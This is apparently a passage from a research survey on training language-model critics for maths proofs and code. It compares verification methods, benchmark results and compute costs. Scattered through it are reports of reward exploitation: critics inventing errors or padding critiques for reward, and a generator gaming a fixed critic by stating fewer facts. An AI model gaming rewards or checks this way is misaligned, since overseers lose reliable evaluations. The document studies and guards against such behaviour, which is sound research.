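These checks show that the model had not started giving the same verdict every time. It also did better than random guessing, rejecting 43% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones. But a critic can reject roughly the right number of answers and still misjudge which ones are wrong, and this model approved more than half of the wrong answers.

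The step-level comparison also depends on the judge. On AIME 2024, the trained model rejected 24% of the steps, while GPT-5 mini marked 19% as wrong and Claude Opus 4.7 marked only 10%. Neither check systematically tested for invented errors or padding. The study is therefore good evidence that the model did not collapse into always approving or always rejecting, but it provides little evidence about whether the explanations were true.

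### Three ways to check a claimed error

Meta-verification uses a model to judge the critique directly. Two alternatives give the checker more evidence, either an expert's notes on the same answer or an outside source that can confirm the claimed error.

Kong and colleagues used expert notes to train a critic for proofs. Experts read each proof to the end, marked the first fatal error and any minor ones, and suggested corrections. During RL, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored how well each critique agreed with these notes. Its scores matched human assessments in 96.7% of cases. When the same model had to find errors itself, without expert notes, it rejected only 32% of invalid proofs for sound reasons. Comparing a critique with known errors is evidently much easier than finding the errors.

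Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 49 critiques they had labelled themselves. The table shows how often each judge model correctly identified a critique as sound or flawed.

| Judge model | Without a human critique | With a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

The sample is small, but the differences are large enough to suggest that developers shouldn't rely on an untrained model for meta-verification. Shao and colleagues trained their meta-verifier on expert ratings of proofs, so it may be much better.

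Checking the reasons seems to improve verdicts only slightly. Kong and colleagues tested their critic on 94 proofs at several stages. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training or checking method | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
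| More annotated proofs, mostly invalid | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepted only if eight checks agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the critic for its reasons raised its rejection rate for invalid proofs by 4.8 points, or fewer than five proofs. Adding valid proofs to the training data produced a much larger gain. The researchers made these proofs by having models repair flawed ones using the experts' corrections.

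Wang and colleagues also found a small gain from adding a critique reward to the verdict reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the second average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match its individual scores. In DeepSeekMath-V2, meta-verification didn't change score accuracy. Its main benefit, if the ratings are right, is that more of the reported errors are real.

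Expert notes are expensive, and scoring against them penalises a critic for finding a real error the expert missed. To reduce the cost, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, so that they could also reward critiques of answers without human notes. This model became less accurate during RL as the critic's writing changed, unless they regularly updated it on critiques with human notes. A meta-verifier could become outdated in the same way, which is another reason to have experts check its ratings.

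In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an external validator instead. The critic reads a generator's answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false statement in a biography or a test that a program would fail. For biographies, the validator checks that the statement appears in the text and compares it with Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward only if the error is real, and the generator gets one only if it is not. The critic therefore gains nothing by inventing errors, and it can't gain by padding its critique because it has to commit to one claim at a time.

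Wu and colleagues tested what happens when parts of this system fail. The table shows results for biographies by a 4-billion-parameter generator.

| Version | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random results | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic stays fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic and generator both train | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

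With random validation, training left the generator slightly worse than before. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the method depends on the validator. A generator can also exploit its critic. With a fixed critic, the share of correct facts was slightly higher than in the full system, but partly because the generator stated fewer facts. On code, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator adapted, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

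An external validator is the strongest of the three checks when a claim is easy to test, but it is less useful for written proofs. Wu and colleagues' reward also never requires the critic to judge an answer correct, so it doesn't teach the critic when to approve. Developers would need to combine it with a verdict reward, or reward approvals as Bottman and Oblomkov did, which gives the critic a chance to bluff.

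### Do critics trained by SFT have the same faults?

SFT has no reward to exploit, but a critic can copy similar faults from its examples. Like a verdict reward, the usual filter accepts a critique with the right verdict regardless of whether its reasoning is sound. Even DeepCritic's stricter filter, which checked the teacher's judgment of every step against the labels, did not check the explanations. If the teacher correctly rejected a step but cited an imaginary error, that critique could become a training example.

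SFT can also produce one-sided verdicts. Before RL, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 5,056 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. The resulting model approved 98.8% of right answers but rejected only 11.4% of wrong ones. These figures exclude almost half of its outputs, which had no readable final verdict. RL that rewarded only correct answers and the required format raised the rejection rate for wrong answers to 21.2%, and adding the critique reward raised it to 42.6%. CTRL's critic apparently had the opposite problem after SFT and rejected too many correct programs.

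A teacher can also pass on answer leakage. If a reasoning model solves problems when it should criticise them, as the one Yang and colleagues tested did, its examples would teach a critic to do the same.

The main difference is that SFT examples stay fixed, whereas RL can amplify any fault that earns reward. The repeated points in Wang and colleagues' experiments appeared only late in training, so an early check would have missed them. With SFT, developers can inspect the critiques before training and could use expert notes or a meta-verifier to remove those with invented errors.

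## Do trained critics help stronger models, and are they still needed?

Trained critics can help generators stronger than the ones they trained with, but the gain varies greatly between benchmarks and is often only a few more problems solved. Developers can also use a general reasoning model with no critic training, which finds errors about as well as some trained critics of the same size, or sample more answers, which can help more than having a model criticize its own work. The strongest argument for critic training is that it also improves models that already reason well.

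### Helping a stronger generator

Xie and colleagues trained CTRL with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator, then tested it with GPT-4o, which solved more than twice as many CodeContests problems as Qwen2.5-Coder when neither had a critic. The table shows the share of problems GPT-4o solved after up to five rounds of criticism.

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
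| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 19.52% | 35.54% | 76.08% |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.61% | 35.18% | 76.61% |
| CTRL | 25.45% | 34.11% | 77.94% |

On CodeContests, CTRL's critiques helped GPT-4o solve about eight more of the 165 problems, while five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques brought no improvement. After one round of CTRL's critiques, GPT-4o had replaced a correct program with an incorrect one on 2.55% of problems, three times the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder. This is mostly because GPT-4o started with more correct programs. GPT-4o lost 12% of its correct programs, and Qwen2.5-Coder lost 11%.

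On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, CTRL helped GPT-4o less than untrained Qwen2.5-Coder did, even though CTRL started from that model. The gap is fewer than two of about 112 problems, too small to show that training made the critic worse. But the result means that CTRL's advantage with GPT-4o comes almost entirely from CodeContests. On MBPP+, CTRL made hardly any difference, while the other two critics lowered the score by 1.1 and 1.6 points.

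CTRL could also judge GPT-4o's answers in other subjects. On JudgeBench, where a model picks the better of two GPT-4o answers, CTRL chose correctly 64.3% of the time across general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, compared with 50% for random choice. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepCritic's 7-billion-parameter critic with a generator ten times as large, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. With the critic's feedback, the generator's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 77.0% to 82.0%, a net gain of 25 problems. The generator corrected 35 wrong answers and made 10 right answers wrong. With critiques from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, it corrected 8 and made 12 wrong.

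After receiving critiques, the large generator repaired 30% of its wrong answers, compared with 18% for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter generator. The large generator may have understood the criticism better, or it may just have been more likely to succeed on a second attempt. Testing a second attempt without a critique would separate the two explanations, but Yang and colleagues didn't do this.

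On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, the 72-billion-parameter model got seven right on its own, eight with the untrained critic, and nine with the trained critic. These differences are too small to support a conclusion. There is better evidence that a small critic can detect errors that a large model misses. On DeepCritic's six test sets, the trained critic had an average F1 of 67.1, compared with 54.6 for the 72-billion-parameter model acting as the critic.

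Tang and colleagues used RefCritic's 14-billion-parameter reasoning critic to filter answers by stronger models, including QwQ, before a majority vote. With 32 answers per problem, this raised QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 1.5 points over an ordinary majority vote, and by 1.1 points over a vote in which QwQ filtered its own answers. Even the larger gain amounts to less than half a problem. The test used only the critic's verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the critic's advice would have helped QwQ.

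### Critics outside their subject

Tang and colleagues trained RefCritic only on mathematics but also tested it on code and science questions. Their results table appears to swap the names of the two critics, because the gains reported in the text for one critic appear under the other's name. The table below pairs each critic with the generator that shares its base model. The first two columns give accuracy after one critique and refinement. The last gives the accuracy of a vote over 16 answers filtered by the critic.

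| Generator and critic | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | GPQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no critic | 18.9% | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained critic | 20.9% | 19.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RefCritic | 22.9% | 20.0% | 24.3% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, no critic | 51.0% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, untrained critic | 52.4% | 57.7% | 60.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, RefCritic | 54.1% | 59.3% | 65.1% |

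On code, RefCritic raised accuracy by 4.0 and 3.1 points, but the untrained critics achieved about half of each gain. On the science questions, its verdicts were more useful than its advice, at least for the reasoning model, whose voting accuracy improved by 3.5 points. Its ability to judge answers seems to have carried over to science better than its ability to explain how to correct them.

Qwen2.5-14B's score of 19.5% on GPQA is below the 25% that random guessing would give, since GPQA questions normally have four options. The model may have had trouble with the answer format, in which case its GPQA scores are weak evidence about science.

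### Critic training or general reasoning?

The DeepCritic and RefCritic papers report opposite results on whether a trained critic beats a general reasoning model of the same size. Yang and colleagues reported an average F1 of 67.1 for DeepCritic and 63.4 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had no critic training. When Tang and colleagues later ran both models on ProcessBench, DeepCritic scored 65.6 and the reasoning model scored 67.5.

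The choice of test sets doesn't explain the reversal. Yang and colleagues averaged over six sets, and the two that don't belong to ProcessBench had narrowed DeepCritic's lead. On the four parts of ProcessBench that both papers used, the results were:

| Part of ProcessBench | DeepCritic, first test | DeepCritic, rerun | Reasoning model, first test | Reasoning model, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 75.3 |
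| MATH | 72.9 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 74.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 60.9 | 60.9 | 56.4 | 63.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 57.2 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 56.9 |
| Average | 66.3 | 65.6 | 61.3 | 67.5 |

DeepCritic's scores barely changed, while the reasoning model gained more than 6 points on average and 10 on the hardest part. Both groups based their prompts on ProcessBench's own, so how they read the output is a more likely cause than the prompts. In the rerun, a second model identified the step each critique had rejected. DeepCritic had learned to stop at the first wrong step and name it. The reasoning model often ignored the instruction to do this and continued to the end of the solution, so it may have made a correct judgment that was missing from its final output but that the second model could recover.

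If this explanation is right, part of DeepCritic's original lead came from giving its verdict in the expected format. That is useful in practice, but a developer could get the same benefit by having a second model read the critiques. Voting over eight critiques also nearly closed the gap in the first test, with scores of 70.5 and 69.9.

SCRIT's critic did worse in the same rerun, scoring 50.0, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model it was trained from, scored 60.2. SCRIT's critic had learned to write a corrected solution after each critique, so a test that only involves finding the first wrong step may not suit it.

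Critic training can still help a reasoning model. R1-Qwen-14B gained more than 8 points on ProcessBench from RefCritic's training, which added to the careful checking that reasoning models had already learned from solving problems. DeepCritic started from an ordinary chat model, so its training had to teach that skill.

### Current models as critics

The general models in those comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Kong and colleagues compared their proof critic, based on an open 35-billion-parameter model, with much stronger models. The table shows the results on their 94 test proofs.

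| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained critic, one check | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |

The trained critic outperformed GPT-5.5 because it accepted more of the valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected slightly more of the invalid ones, but it also rejected over a third of the valid ones. On the full set of 888 proofs, Kong and colleagues classified 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections as too strict, because it treated conventional omissions or choices of notation as serious errors. Much of what the critic learned was therefore how experts distinguish minor slips from fatal errors.

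The critic may also have had an advantage on these problems, because it could have seen other proofs of the same theorems in training. Kong and colleagues collected its training proofs by having many models attempt the benchmark's problems.

Their data also show why general ability alone isn't enough. Across eleven models and 31 problems, the models that wrote better proofs were also much better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs, so the correlation between how well models wrote proofs and how well they judged them overall was only 0.21.

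A developer can improve a general model's judgment without training it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have a model check a proof several times and reject it if any check finds an error. Their best version first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 300 solutions to Olympiad-level problems, this raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 78.0 to 84.9. A majority vote among repeated checks hardly helped, since most checks miss a subtle error and outvote the one that finds it.

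Huang and colleagues also read cases in which a model had rejected a proof that the benchmark's annotators had marked valid. Eight of ten such rejections by Gemini 3 Pro Preview pointed to a critical error that the annotators had missed. Nine of GPT-5's twenty did the same, and another nine pointed to minor errors. Eighteen of twenty by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B were nonsense. When a critic is stronger than the annotators, a benchmark can therefore count its correct rejections as mistakes. Some of GPT-5.5's false rejections in Kong and colleagues' test could also have been correct, although those annotators had doctoral-level training.

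For code, the 2026 results show that training helps small critics, but they don't settle whether the strongest general models need it. *SWE-Critix* tested 30-billion-parameter critics on 43,445 recorded coding-agent runs, about 66% of which had passed their tests. The untrained reasoning model approved almost everything and recognised only 51 of the 14,704 failures. Its accuracy was 57%, partly because many of its answers were unreadable.

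Supervised fine-tuning raised the critic's accuracy to 66%, no better than approving every run. The critic now recognised 62% of failures, but it also rejected a third of the successes. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 78%, and the critic then recognised 85% of successes and 64% of failures. Results depended heavily on where the tasks came from. On R2E-Gym, one of the three sources, the final critic scored 62%, below the 68% it would have got by approving every run. The paper leaves a comparison with stronger general models for later work.

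Gandhi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, a strong general model, as a critic because it was also the teacher for their own 4-billion-parameter critic. With advice from Opus, an agent based on Qwen3-32B resolved 26.8% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified, up from 8.8% without a critic. With advice from the small critic after SFT, the same agent resolved 11.4%. Further training of the small critic added at most 5 points for any agent, so it remained far behind its teacher.

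The small critic's advantage is its price. Opus raised the average cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28. For one agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a trained critic reduced the total cost from $0.07 to $0.03 because the agent needed fewer steps. The small critics also improved results in seven programming languages absent from their training, but only by 2.6 to 3.6 points.

### Would more answers do as well?

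A critique and a refinement cost computation that could pay for more answers instead. The usual baseline is a majority vote over several answers.

Without critic training, self-criticism does worse than voting with the same number of generated tokens. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made this comparison for seven prompting methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. None of the 36 comparisons showed a reliable advantage over voting, and ten showed a reliable loss. In one method, Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. On 150 MATH-500 problems, the largest model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine, the same as with a single attempt, which used a fifth of the tokens. Voting with as many tokens as Self-Refine scored 73.0%.

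Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, ran a similar test with trained critics, which they fine-tuned on verdicts and reasoning by GPT-4o. The critic checked each of $S$ solutions $V$ times, and the solution with the highest average score won. If one check uses $\lambda$ times as many tokens as one solution, the cost, in units of one solution, is

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V).$$

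The critics' checks were about twice as long as the solutions ($\lambda = 2$), so a solution with 32 checks took as much computation as 65 solutions without any. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter critic needed eight times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. QwQ-32B, which had no critic training, needed four times as much to match voting on AIME 2025.

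Training still made the critic more efficient. An untrained version needed up to 16 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong and more votes can't correct it. On AIME 2024, using the trained critic almost doubled accuracy compared with voting, but took 256 times as much computation.

Singhi and colleagues studied how to choose among answers, not how to revise them. RefCritic's results allow a rough comparison for revision, although Tang and colleagues didn't match the costs. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

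| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Vote over 8 answers | 19.2% | 16.5% | 52.2% |
| One answer, revised with RefCritic | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

If an answer takes $L$ tokens on average, the eight-answer vote uses $8L$ tokens. A RefCritic critique averages about 3,500 tokens, so the revised answer takes at most $2L + 3{,}500$ in total, which is fewer than the vote whenever $L$ is above about 580. AIME answers are probably longer than that, since smaller Qwen2.5 models averaged about 540 tokens on the easier MATH-500 problems in Mirzaei's tests. RefCritic therefore probably did better here with less computation. A vote over 64 answers reached 23.3% on AIME 2025, slightly more than the revised answer, but only 16.6% on AIME 2024.

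For the reasoning model R1-Qwen-14B, voting over eight answers beat a single revised answer on all three sets, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. RefCritic was more useful as a filter. When it filtered eight answers before the vote, the vote reached 65.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 62.0% for an ordinary vote over 64 answers. On AIME 2024 the two methods were about equal, at 80.4% and 80.1%. The critiques of the eight answers take about 64,000 tokens in total. The 56 extra answers take more than that if they average over about 1,150 tokens each, and a reasoning model's answers to such problems are usually longer.

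These estimates leave out the compute needed to train the critic and process its input, but they are still more favourable to critics than Singhi and colleagues' results. One reason may be that RL made RefCritic's verdicts accurate enough to need only one critique per answer, whereas Singhi and colleagues averaged the verdicts of many.

Revision can also be efficient without a critique. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising. On the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 11.7% higher with this method than with a vote over 20 answers, while using almost the same number of tokens.

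The comparison is harder for code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a simple vote doesn't work. Choosing among the attempts requires another method, such as running tests or using a critic's verdict. Xie and colleagues only simulated independent sampling, with invented success rates, and didn't compare CTRL with real extra attempts.

### What other groups can reuse

The papers differ in what they offer to outside groups:

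| System | Release announced in the paper | What retraining requires |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic | Data and models | RL on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| CTRL | A project page | RL on a 32-billion-parameter model, with about 1.2 million program revisions to test |
| RefCritic | None in the main text | RL on 14-billion-parameter models, with up to 2.5 million refinements |
| *SWE-Critix* | Models after SFT and after RL, data and training code | About 68,000 processor-hours for RL |
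| Kong and colleagues' proof critic | Critic, code and data | About 2,000 expert annotations, unless the released ones suffice |

DeepCritic is the easiest to reproduce. Its base model and human labels are public, and training needs no second model to write refinements. An outside group can also reuse its 4,500 written critiques.

CTRL's programming problems are public too, and the sandbox for testing programs is open source, but running a 32-billion-parameter critic and generator together takes much more compute. RefCritic used public models and problems, but anyone repeating the work would have to rebuild its 10,000 filtered critiques, and small differences in the filter could change the result.

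The *SWE-Critix* release includes written analyses by GPT-5.5, so other groups don't have to pay to generate them again. They could repeat the SFT stage in about 15 hours on 128 Huawei AI processors. The RL stage took 533 hours on 128 processors of a newer type, so most university groups couldn't repeat the full training. They could still test the released models on new agents and tasks, or compare them with current general models, which the paper hasn't done.
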